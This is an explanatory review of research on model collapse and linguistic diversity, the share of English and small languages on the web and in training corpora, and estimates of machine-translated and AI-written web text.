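In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained five models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families on their own English output. Each model wrote 3,000 texts per generation, with no human text mixed in, and Liu tracked 17 linguistic features over 11 generations. In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Some standard measures of complexity rose at the same time, so the text looked more elaborate even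 as it lost several constructions that people use to ask questions, qualify claims and describe imagined situations.

Liu proposes that constructions decline faster when they need more layers of grammar. Across all five models combined, this "structural depth" predicted a feature's decline better than its original frequency did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. The relation did not appear when Liu trained on human text. The evidence is weaker for any single model. The correlation for GPT-2 alone was 0.37, which could easily be chance with only 17 features, and exclamation marks, which need almost no grammar, fell by 99%.

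Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, put more weight on frequency. They ran ten generations with two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of 50 English constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rare constructions such as rhetorical questions often depend on context or complex grammar, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, a language seems more at risk of losing diversity if much of its available text is already rare to the model.

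The same experiment covered verbs in three languages. The share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. By the third generation, models were writing "wringed" for "wrung". People also make rare verbs regular over time, and the models' pattern closely matched a curve from research on human speakers, but human communities also invent new forms. When another model kept only the most useful 70% of passages, English regularity rose only to 0.71. Discarding 30% at random did not have the same benefit on a related measure of sentence structure. A filter that favors useful text can preserve some variety, but these tests do not show that it would preserve minority opinions.

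Whether diversity appears to rise or fall also depends on what researchers count. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer different words than the first, but it used the remaining words more evenly. A measure dominated by common words would therefore have shown an increase in diversity. The number of different words is the more relevant measure for rare words in a small language.

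Some dramatic results may come from the software rather than from training on model output. Srivastava cites Liu and Han (2026), who reported a rapid loss of vocabulary and then traced it to random numbers that their program reused in every generation. The rapid loss went away when they changed those numbers. The three 2026 experiments on language described here also train each new model only on synthetic text, so they are better evidence of which forms are vulnerable than of how quickly real models will lose them.

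### The missing multilingual experiment

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a multilingual model repeatedly on its own output in many languages and measured what happened to the small ones. None appears to have tested a mixture of cultures this way either. Jarvis and colleagues call the question open. The prediction that small languages will suffer first is based on the mathematics and on experiments in one language at a time.

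Several studies come close to measuring how languages compete for space when a model trains on model output. Srivastava ran the training loop in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, but used a separate model for each, so the languages did not compete. The verb experiment in English, German and Turkish did not measure competition either, and all three languages have plenty of text.

In a preliminary test, Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages written in the Latin alphabet, then added generated sentences to each set. Scores shifted most for the languages that GPT-2 predicted poorly, and the sets became more alike. But the test was a single step, without repeated training, and they give two conflicting figures for the number of sentences. The scores for Swedish and Polish shifted most, and neither is a small language on the web. The result probably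 reflects GPT-2's mostly English training more than how small languages fare over generations of models.

A language can also almost disappear from a model's output during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a model that practised mathematics problems in Ukrainian. As its accuracy rose, the proportion of Ukrainian in its written reasoning dropped almost to zero. Training on four languages brought Ukrainian back to about 80%, but accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on one test and 14 on another than with Ukrainian-only training. The model was not learning from a corpus of its own text, so this is not model collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' sense. Ukrainian declined because reasoning in another language earned more reward, rather than through sampling error.

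A direct test would start with one corpus in perhaps ten languages of very different sizes, then train a model, generate text and use that text in the next round of training, several times over. In different runs, the generated text would replace the existing corpus, be added to it, or be added to it before a sample was drawn for training. Only some runs would receive new native text each round. Researchers would have to score each language separately and check whether its texts still contained judgments absent from the English texts. Small models would make this practical, but their results might not carry over to large ones.

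## How much text is in English, and whether the share of small languages is falling

When models train on model output, how long a language lasts depends partly on how much text it starts with. Nobody has measured each language's share of the whole web, which has perhaps 40 billion pages. Estimates of English's share in 2026 range from 20% to 50%, mostly because the people who make them count different things.

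### What the main counts measure

The most quoted figures come from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies websites use and treats language as one of them. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026. Each site counts equally, whether it is a bakery's two pages or a newspaper's archive. According to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software usually checks a few sample pages per site about once a month.

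Common Crawl counts pages instead. Since August 2018 it has identified their languages with Compact Language Detector 2, a program that recognizes 160 languages and returns up to three for each page, according to Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation. The official percentages use only the first language returned. In 2021, 46.3% of pages were in English, 6.0% in Russian, 5.4% in German and 5.3% in Chinese, according to a table reproduced in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025). This count matters most for training corpora because most of them start from these pages.

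The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil-society organization, gives a much lower figure. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that English accounted for 20.1% of all web pages in April 2026 and Chinese for 19.0%. OBDILCI says this is an approximation, not a measurement. The calculation, described in OBDILCI's *Main Project*, starts from the number of people online who speak each language and assumes that the supply of pages roughly follows demand. It then adjusts each language's share using indicators such as internet traffic and the languages that software supports. OBDILCI guesses that the results are accurate to within about 20%.

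In 2026 OBDILCI also began counting directly, by drawing random samples from Tranco, a list of the million most visited websites, and recording every language in which each site is available. OBDILCI's *Main Project 2* reports that 67.5% of these sites had an English version in June 2026, but English made up only 20.1% of "pages". A "page" here means one language version of a site, so a site available in English and Danish counts once for each, however many pages it has. About 37% of the sites were multilingual, and these averaged 7.45 languages. A hundred sites therefore had about 341 language versions, of which 67.5, or roughly 20%, were English.

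| Count | Unit | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, August 2026 | Websites | 49.5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Common Crawl, 2021 | Pages, by main language | 46.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| OBDILCI model, April 2026 | Estimated pages on the whole web | 20.1% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| OBDILCI direct count, June 2026 | Language versions of popular sites | 20.1% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

Much of the gap between the first row and the last comes from how multilingual sites are counted. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* illustrates this with an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages, of which 25 pages, or 40%, are in English. Three of the sites have English pages, and two of those also have pages in other languages. If each site can have only one language and English takes precedence, English accounts for three of the five sites, or 60%. If every language version of a site counts separately,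 English accounts for three of the eight versions, or 37.5%.

W3Techs's figures suggest that it nearly always assigns one language to each site, though it does not say so. Its percentages for 38 languages in January 2026 add up to 99.9%, and the total would exceed 100% if many sites were counted under more than one language. According to OBDILCI, figures from two other companies fit the pattern that English has a higher share when each site is assigned one language. Dataprovider, which assigned one language to each of 99 million sites, put English at 51.3% in January 2023. Netsweeper, which says it examined 12 billion individual pages, put English at 26.3% that June but has not explained how it chose the pages.

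A shrinking English share could even mean that people are translating more text out of English. If a hotel chain translates its English website into nine other languages, English falls from 100% to 10% of the site's language versions. OBDILCI partly attributes the rapid growth of multilingual sites to AI tools.

The measured share of English also depends on which sites are counted. In May 2026, English was the language of 47.8% of the top million websites but 59.8% of the top thousand, according to W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026). OBDILCI suspects that Tranco mostly misses the sites that people in China visit. Mislabeling may also hide Chinese sites, since about half of those in one small OBDILCI sample were tagged as English. In OBDILCI's direct count, the program could not process 47% of the sites, including 16% that blocked it.

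The example of Hindi shows that these counts are not enough to judge how well a large but poorly represented language is doing. Hindi has 3.8% of pages in OBDILCI's model, 0.9% of language versions in the direct count and less than 0.1% of websites at W3Techs. The W3Techs figure may well be too low. Even W3Techs' administrator, replying to a complaint in Andrea's forum thread *Rankings* (2010), admitted to having expected more Hindi. But OBDILCI's model cannot show that Hindi has far less text than its number of speakers would suggest, because it assumes from the start that the amount of text in a language roughly matches its number of speakers.

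### The rise and fall of English at W3Techs

W3Techs' figures seem to show that English's share of websites rose until 2022 and then fell. The figures below, for 1 January of each year, come from its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

| Language | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6% | 54.0% | 63.6% | 49.4% |
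| German | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Japanese | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Portuguese | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Turkish | 1.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Persian | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% |

W3Techs was probably looking at a different set of sites, because the web itself almost certainly did not change like this. If no German websites disappeared between 2019 and 2022, a fall in their share from 6% to 2% would have required the total number of websites to triple in three years and the number of English ones to grow about three and a half times. Most of that growth would then have had to reverse, since German was back at nearly 6% by 2026. A change in how W3Techs labeled multilingual sites would not explain why Turkish and Persian rose and fell along with English.

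English's share of websites fell fastest between October 2022 and January 2023, from 61.1% to 57.7%, according to W3Techs' *Historical quarterly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2025), but it is harder to say why. In November 2022 the company stopped using Alexa, Amazon's ranking of websites by traffic. OBDILCI's *English@Web* describes this as a change of sample, from Alexa's ten million sites to Tranco's one million. According to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*, however, the company uses the rankings only for reports about popular sites, and its full sample contains "many millions" of websites. W3Techs' figures for May 2026 support this, since English's share of the full sample, 49.7%, differs from its share of the top million.

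The switch cannot explain the whole swing. The English share had been rising for four years before it, had already slipped to 61.9% by July 2022, and kept falling until early 2025, although the software revisits most sites about once a month. W3Techs does not seem to have published an explanation. The decline began before ChatGPT appeared, also in November 2022. Since early 2025 the English share has stayed between 49.2% and 49.7%.

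Trends in Common Crawl need similar care. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) stresses that comparisons of its archives over time must account for differences between crawls. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and since October 2024 volunteers have been sending it addresses of pages in other languages. A small language's share could therefore rise because the crawler found more of its pages, even if nobody had written new ones.

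English may have been further ahead in Common Crawl's early crawls. According to a download page titled *raw data*, the 2012 and 2013 crawls held about 23 times as many bytes of text in English as in German. In 2021, English had fewer than nine times as many pages as German. Some of that difference may be real growth in German, but pages vary in length, and Common Crawl had changed how it chose them.

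### Languages with a hundredth of a percent

W3Techs' figures provide little information about small languages because W3Techs rounds them to a tenth of a percent. Bengali, which has more than 200 million native speakers, first reached 0.1% in August 2026. A language's share of websites could quadruple from 0.01% to 0.04%, and W3Techs would still list it as "less than 0.1%".

In Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, Gujarati, an Indian language with about 65 million native speakers, accounted for 0.0127% of pages. Amharic, which about 35 million people speak as a first language, mainly in Ethiopia, accounted for 0.0046%. These figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report that software generated from Common Crawl's statistics. Keenable warns that automatic extraction can introduce errors, so the exact decimals are less certain than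 the order of magnitude.

Each of Common Crawl's monthly archives holds roughly 2 to 3 billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. At those shares, a crawl of 2 billion pages would include about 250,000 pages in Gujarati, or one for every 260 native speakers, and 90,000 in Amharic, or one for every 380. English, at its 2021 share, would have more than 900 million pages, or about three for every five speakers, even counting those who speak it as a second language.

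BuiltWith's *Language Usage Distribution in the Top 1 Million Sites*, a separate commercial count, shows a similar pattern among popular websites. It lists 391 sites in Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, but only 240 in Marathi and 225 in Telugu, two Indian languages with around 80 million native speakers each. Popular sites are not a fair sample of all writing in a language, however.

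Most languages do not appear in Common Crawl's percentages because the detector has labels for only 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In a test prompted by a user's question in the thread *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, the detector labeled a Montenegrin passage Bosnian when it was written in the Latin alphabet and Serbian when in Cyrillic.

Even where text has a language label, article counts can be erratic. *Infini-News* (2026) examines 1.3 billion news articles that Common Crawl collected over about ten years. English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each have millions of articles a month. The five low-resource languages it compares them with have between ten thousand and a million times fewer, and in some months the crawler found none. One newspaper that opens, closes or blocks the crawler can therefore make the whole language's output appear to rise or fall sharply.

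The amount of text in a smaller language can grow quickly without its share growing. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two collections of web text in South Slavic languages such as Slovenian and Bulgarian, gathered two years apart. The newer collection has up to twice as many texts, and on average 82% of them are new. Only about 20% of the older texts appear in it. The rest may have gone offline, or the second crawl may have missed them. Either way, a developer who trained only on the newer collection would lose them, so whether developers replace old text or add to it matters for human writing as well as for model output. These languages have much more text than Amharic, so they may not be a good guide to it.

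### From the web to the training corpus

Developers select and clean web text before training on it, and their choices can change a language's share more than several years of growth or decline online. The HPLT project builds open corpora from web archives, including Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that the Internet Archive's large general crawls yielded four to eight times less text per gigabyte than Common Crawl. Leaving them out would still have removed much of the text in some languages. The Internet Archive supplied more than 70% of the text for 49 languages before cleaning, but for only six after cleaning and deduplication.

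A corpus can cover many languages but have little text in most of them. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes an open collection that covers 2,282 languages, but only 155 of them count as high- or medium-resource. The other 2,127 add to the language count but contribute little text each. FineWeb2 leaves English out, so the balance of a corpus built from it depends on how much English the developer adds.

The final training mix can greatly affect the share of text in languages other than English. In 2021, more than half of Common Crawl's pages were in other languages, while 7% of the tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models were multilingual. The figures are not directly comparable, because much of the K2-Horizon mix was not web text. Still, the team could have doubled the multilingual share even if no new pages had appeared on the web.

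Most leading laboratories do not publish comparable figures, so their training data might have a much better or much worse mix of languages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has audited public datasets. Its paper *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traces the origins of 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The text part covers 3,717 datasets used for post-training, such as collections of questions with model answers, but not the web text used in pretraining.

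The number of languages in these datasets had risen to 608 by 2024. To see whether the data had also become more evenly spread, Longpre and colleagues calculated Gini coefficients, which are 0 if every language has the same amount of data and close to 1 if one language has nearly all of it. The coefficients stayed above 0.7, and only the one for text across language families had fallen significantly since 2013, apparently because of a few large multilingual projects. Most of the datasets that followed these projects were again in a single language.

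The Gini coefficient can stay flat even when small languages gain text. Suppose nine languages have one unit of text each and a tenth has 91. The coefficient is 0.81, and it stays at 0.81 if all ten double their text. If ten more languages instead join the original collection with a hundredth of a unit each, it rises to 0.90, although no language has lost text. This assumes that the calculation ignores languages with no data. Longpre and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that small languages have not caught up, but they may still have gained text.

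The audit also found that organizations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text in the datasets, measured in tokens, while Africa and South America each accounted for less than 0.2%. An organization's location is only a rough guide to the perspectives in its data, since a university in Berlin can publish a collection written entirely by Tanzanians. The audit may also have missed datasets that never reached the large international platforms. But Longpre and colleagues searched catalogues of Arabic, Indian and Southeast Asian data, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to a failure to look beyond English.

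### Whether "shrinking" is the right word

Showing that small languages are shrinking as a share of available text would require a count that used the same method for several years and measured hundredths of a percent reliably. W3Techs' figures are too coarse, and its sample seems to have changed. OBDILCI's model depends on assumptions about speakers, and Common Crawl's percentages partly reflect which pages its crawler visits. In W3Techs' imperfect data, several mid-sized languages have a larger share than in 2015. Ukrainian rose from 0.1% to 0.7% and Danish from 0.3% to 0.4%, but Arabic fell from 0.8% to 0.6%.

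The evidence therefore fits "small and not catching up" better than "shrinking". It is hard to dispute that languages such as Gujarati and Amharic have small shares. The evidence that they are not catching up is strongest for public post-training data up to 2024 and much weaker for the web, where most of these counts would not show a language doubling its share from 0.01% to 0.02%. Such a gain would also mean less if most of the new pages were translations.

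## Machine-translated and AI-written text on the web

A language can gain pages on the web while losing native text, meaning text that people composed in that language. Suppose a language has 200,000 pages in a crawl of 2 billion, and 80% of them, or 160,000, are native. A few years later, in a crawl of the same size, it has 300,000 pages, but only 40% of them, or 120,000, are native. The language's share of the crawl has risen by half, while the share made up of its native pages has fallen by a quarter.

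These figures are invented. Real counts of pages by language give only the first number in each pair, so researchers have to get the second in other ways. They can find translated text by looking for the same sentences in several languages, or they can run software that checks for patterns typical of AI-written text.

### Sentences that turn up in many languages

Machine-translated web pages are rarely labelled as such. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred machine translation from the number of languages in which a sentence appears. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that other researchers had drawn from 32 Common Crawl archives. Those researchers used a program called LASER to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which are similar for sentences with the same meaning in any language.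 They counted two sentences in different languages as translations of each other if their numbers were unusually similar.

Thompson and colleagues then merged all pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair joined English "hello" to Spanish "hola" and another joined "hello" to Portuguese "olá", the three became one group. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, sorted into 2.2 billion groups. They then counted the languages in each group. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text.

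The last step was to estimate how good the translations were. CometQE, a program that predicts the marks human judges would give a translation, scored a random sample of a million sentence pairs from each of eight language combinations, such as English to German. Translations scored 6.2 points lower when the sentence existed in eight or more languages than when it existed in two. The score dropped in all eight combinations and for sentences of different lengths.

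| Languages in the group | Share of the 6.4 billion sentences | Average quality score | English sentences on "conversation and opinion" | Length of English sentences (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% | 104 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% | 86 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% | 71 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% | 60 |

A publisher who pays people to translate a text into eight languages has no obvious reason to accept worse work than one who pays for a single translation. Software can translate into eight languages almost as cheaply as into one, and it made more mistakes than professionals did then. Thompson and colleagues concluded that software had produced most of the text in the large groups. They did not establish this sentence by sentence, but the developers of ParaCrawl, another web collection, told them that a few simple rules for removing the output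 of common translation plug-ins deleted most of the sentence pairs in small languages that popular translation systems cover.

The last three rows of the table add up to 57.1% of the sentences in the collection, which contains only sentences with a match in another language. In the crawls, just 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had a match. Readers have often taken the 57.1% to mean that machines translated 57% of the web, but it leaves out text that nobody translated and includes originals and human translations.

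The problem is probably much worse in small languages, though harder to measure. If a sentence exists in eight languages, at least seven versions are translations. Thompson and colleagues could calculate the fraction of sentences with a match in another language for only 54 of the 90 languages, because nobody had published totals for the smallest 36. Among those 54, the less common languages had matches for a large fraction of their sentences. Common Crawl may exaggerate this fraction, since its crawler follows links and many pages link to their own translations. The finding also doesn't extend to the thousands of languages that translation software did not cover.

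The translated text was also unrepresentative of English writing. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics, and the share classed as "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% among sentences found in two languages to 40.1% among those found in eight or more. The shares for business, news, and books and arts all fell. When Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences, most came from articles that took little expertise to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, or six tips for new boat owners. The English versions showed no signs of translation. The team concluded that people had written the articles in English to earn advertising money, then translated them in bulk for the same reason.

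That was a small check on one topic. If the result holds more widely, a great deal of low-quality English advice has been translated into small languages. Such advice rests on assumptions about bosses, families and what a good life is, and a model trained on the translations could learn those assumptions as if local writers held them.

### Evidence on translation since 2020

The archives behind these figures date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots and much of the recent progress in translation software. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on newer archives. More recent evidence comes mostly from people who build corpora and examine them.

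The South Slavic collections in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* are the most useful case because the same team crawled the same national webs with nearly the same software in 2021–22 and again in 2024. The team manually checked the websites that supplied the most text and found that sites consisting mainly of machine-generated or machine-translated text supplied a much larger share of the second crawl. After the team removed these sites, the new collection still had 57% more words than the old one, so the growth did not come from them. Smaller sites that nobody inspected may have contributed to it.

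Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, asked native or fluent speakers to read random documents from a new version of the HPLT corpus, which includes crawls up to 2025. The documents had already passed the corpus's filters. The speakers read an average of about 350 documents in each of 23 languages and marked text as "unnatural" if it was very obvious machine translation, a list of search keywords or mostly boilerplate. The estimated share of unnatural text was 24–30% for Czech, 13–23% for Japanese and 10–21% for French, but 0–5% for Yoruba and at most 1% for Catalan.

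Judgments of unnaturalness can vary widely between annotators. Of the two who read the Czech texts, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other marked 1%. The category also includes faults other than translation, and annotators would not mark a fluent machine translation. The low figure for Yoruba is therefore compatible with either very little machine translation or a good deal of it. Closer inspection is possible for single languages, as in an audit of Yiddish corpora and editors' reports on small Wikipedia editions.

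Software also translates text into English. An automatic classifier labeled 3.3% of the English documents in the previous HPLT release as machine-translated, according to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. Some of those documents may bring perspectives from other languages into English, whereas the usual worry is that translation spreads English perspectives into other languages.

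### Telling a human translation from a machine translation

A developer who wants to remove machine translation needs a program that can recognize it without seeing the original. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested such programs in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. They took human translations, had several systems translate the same originals, and measured how well detectors could tell the two apart.

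General chatbots did badly at telling machine translations from human ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 correctly identified 68–74% of the human translations of European Union legislation into English but only 16–23% of the machine translations. In Swahili, they identified between 14% and 46% of machine translations, depending on the model and the kind of text. Adding six labeled examples to the prompt did not consistently help, and it made them worse in Spanish. They mostly labeled fluent text as human. With the examples, they flagged about 45% of the poorest machine translations and about 16% of the best.

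Classifiers trained for the task did better, especially on longer passages. Yemanberhan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on human and machine text, so guessing would score 50%. Two classifiers scored 51–75% on single sentences and 62–97% on passages of up to 300 tokens, and the longer passages gave higher scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both classifiers did worse on translation systems that were not in their training data. On longer passages of legislation in English, one of them identified 94% of the output of familiar systems and 85% of the output of new ones. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests included only familiar systems, so the high scores there (up to 97% in Afrikaans) may not hold for text on the web.

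All the texts in this experiment were translations, so it did not test whether native writing can be told apart from machine translation. That may be easier than telling human translation from machine translation, because human translations also have translationese. Someone collecting native text would want to reject human translations too.

The results also matter for updating the figures from Thompson and colleagues, who inferred that text was machine-translated partly from its poor quality. That gap in quality should shrink as translation software improves, even if people use it more. Counting the languages in which a sentence appears would still work, because it does not depend on mistakes.

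### Three counts of AI-written English

Matching sentences across languages does not find text that a model composed from scratch. If a chatbot writes a new article in Swahili about saving money, for example, the article has no English counterpart to match. To find such text, researchers use detectors, programs that estimate the likelihood that a model wrote a text from its word choice and sentence structure. Three much-quoted studies used detectors in 2026, but they looked only at English.

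In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the earliest saved copy of each page. They ran a commercial detector, Pangram v3, on each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

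Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers both old and new pages. Pew sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives and scored them with Open Pangram, a free AI-text detector. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they are not a random subset.

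The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the digital marketing agency Graphite. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles of at least 100 words from Common Crawl, published from January 2020 to March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors and counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In May 2026, Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presented this as a sign that the growth in AI-written articles had leveled off.

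| Study | Sample (English only) | Detector | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive, 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | New websites | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 Common Crawl pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | All pages | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated pages among them | Open Pangram | Pages published since ChatGPT | 35% |
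| Graphite | 55,400 Common Crawl articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | New articles | About 50% since early 2025 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the fourth column. Pew's two figures would be consistent if 29% of the pages in the crawl were newer than ChatGPT and 35% of those were AI-written, since 0.29 × 0.35 is about 0.10. Graphite's figure is higher than the other two partly because it covers articles, which marketing departments order in bulk, and leaves out shops, forums and home pages. Axios reports that people and software now produce many articles together, which makes the distinction between human and AI-written text less clear for detectors.

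Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). None of the results is close to that forecast, which is the best known.

Pew describes its 35% as broadly in line with Dolezal and colleagues' 35%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both detectors come from Pangram and tend to miss the same texts. On one set of test texts, a newer commercial Pangram detector missed 36% of the AI-written texts that Pangram's free detector had missed, but only 4% of those the free one had caught. The other two detectors Graphite used, from different companies, show a similar rise in AI-written articles, so the trend is not limited to Pangram's results.

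### A larger count, with a correction for errors

The test of the two Pangram detectors comes from the largest study so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Visokay and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among pages entirely in English, the estimate is 32.8%, three times Pew's figure for July 2026, although both teams used Open Pangram.

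One reason is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have been written by humans. Visokay and colleagues calculated from test texts that the detector catches 72.5% of AI-written English. At that rate, Pew's 10% becomes (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or about 13%, so the correction alone explains little of the gap. But Visokay and colleagues set the detector to flag text more readily, and it flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter setting therefore probably caught less than 72.5% of AI text. Visokay and colleagues also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and similar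 clutter before scoring.

A third team, He and Govindan (2026), used a different detector and also found a share well above 10%. Their paper, *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole websites instead of pages. They scored 15 pages per site with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, and combined the scores to classify the site. In tests, this cut the rate of missed AI sites from about 15% with one page to 1.5%. They estimated that AI-written text dominated 20.9% of English sites in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They call this a lower bound because free detectors often miss text from the newest models. Among English pages with a reasonable amount of prose, the AI-written share now looks more likely to be between a fifth and a third than a tenth.

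Visokay and colleagues also found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. This is partly compatible with Graphite's finding, because Graphite measures new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure everything in the crawl, old and new. If 10 of 100 pages are AI-written and people add 50 new pages, half of them AI-written, the total share rises from 10% to 23% even though the share among new pages has not changed. This explains why the total share keeps growing, but not really why it is growing faster. Either the AI-written share has been catching up on the kinds of page that Graphite excludes, or AI tools have increased the number of pages that people publish.

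### Languages other than English

Pages with no English had less AI text than English-only pages in August 2026, an estimated 17.0% against 32.8%. The gap had been under one percentage point in early 2023. Visokay and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because English pages are more often long, commercial or poorly linked, and found that it did not.

The 17.0% estimate for other languages is much less reliable than the one for English. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the AI-written texts in its non-English test set, so most of the 17.0% comes from the correction rather than from pages the detector flagged. That detection rate is an average over a handful of languages, and the test texts came from models of about 2023. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the team had no test texts.

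Suppose a detector flags 6% of the pages in some language and never flags a human-written page. If it catches 36% of AI-written text in that language, the true share of AI-written pages is about 17%. If it catches 70%, as the newest commercial Pangram model did on the same tests, the share is under 9%. If it catches only 15%, as Binoculars did, the share is 40%. For a language without test texts, nobody knows which of these rates applies.

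The 17.0% figure is also weak evidence about small languages, because most non-English pages are in large ones such as Russian, German and Chinese. Jarvis and colleagues' forecast that small languages will be the first to suffer from model output therefore remains untested. The South Slavic crawls suggest that machine-generated text is growing rapidly in some mid-sized languages, but that team judged whole sites by eye and did not separate AI-written text from machine translation.

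### More alike and more cheerful

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about the spread of AI-written text, including that it narrows the range of ideas online. They measured the share of AI-written text in each of their monthly samples, then looked for anything that rose or fell with that share. They also asked 853 American adults which of these fears they had.

Two of the six effects appeared in the data. In months with more AI-written text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The similarity measure turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares the lists in pairs. AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were, and they scored about twice as high on positive sentiment.

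Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in false statements, although 75% of respondents expected one. They also did not find fewer links to outside sources, more padding, or a more uniform style. A more uniform style was the most common fear, shared by 83% of respondents.

These negative results are not very strong. With so few monthly samples, a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, and the one for style was 0.24. The measure of style was also crude, because it compared the sets of three-letter sequences in two texts, and two pages can have a similar style without sharing many of those. The positive results may not be due to AI, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with its spread.

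The similarity measure does not control for subject, which is the main weakness of this evidence about perspectives. Two AI-written pages may be similar because both are about skin care, not because they take the same view of it. The absolute scores were low for both kinds of page (0.070 and 0.053, where identical texts score 1), as expected for pages picked at random from the whole web. The finding shows that AI-written pages cover a narrower range of content, but not that they express fewer opinions on any one subject.

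### What detectors miss

All the counts leave out posts and comments that are too short for detectors, and anything behind a login or inside an app, where crawlers have no access. People probably do much of their informal writing in these places, especially in languages they speak more often than they publish in. The counts therefore represent the pages that corpora draw on better than they represent online writing as a whole.

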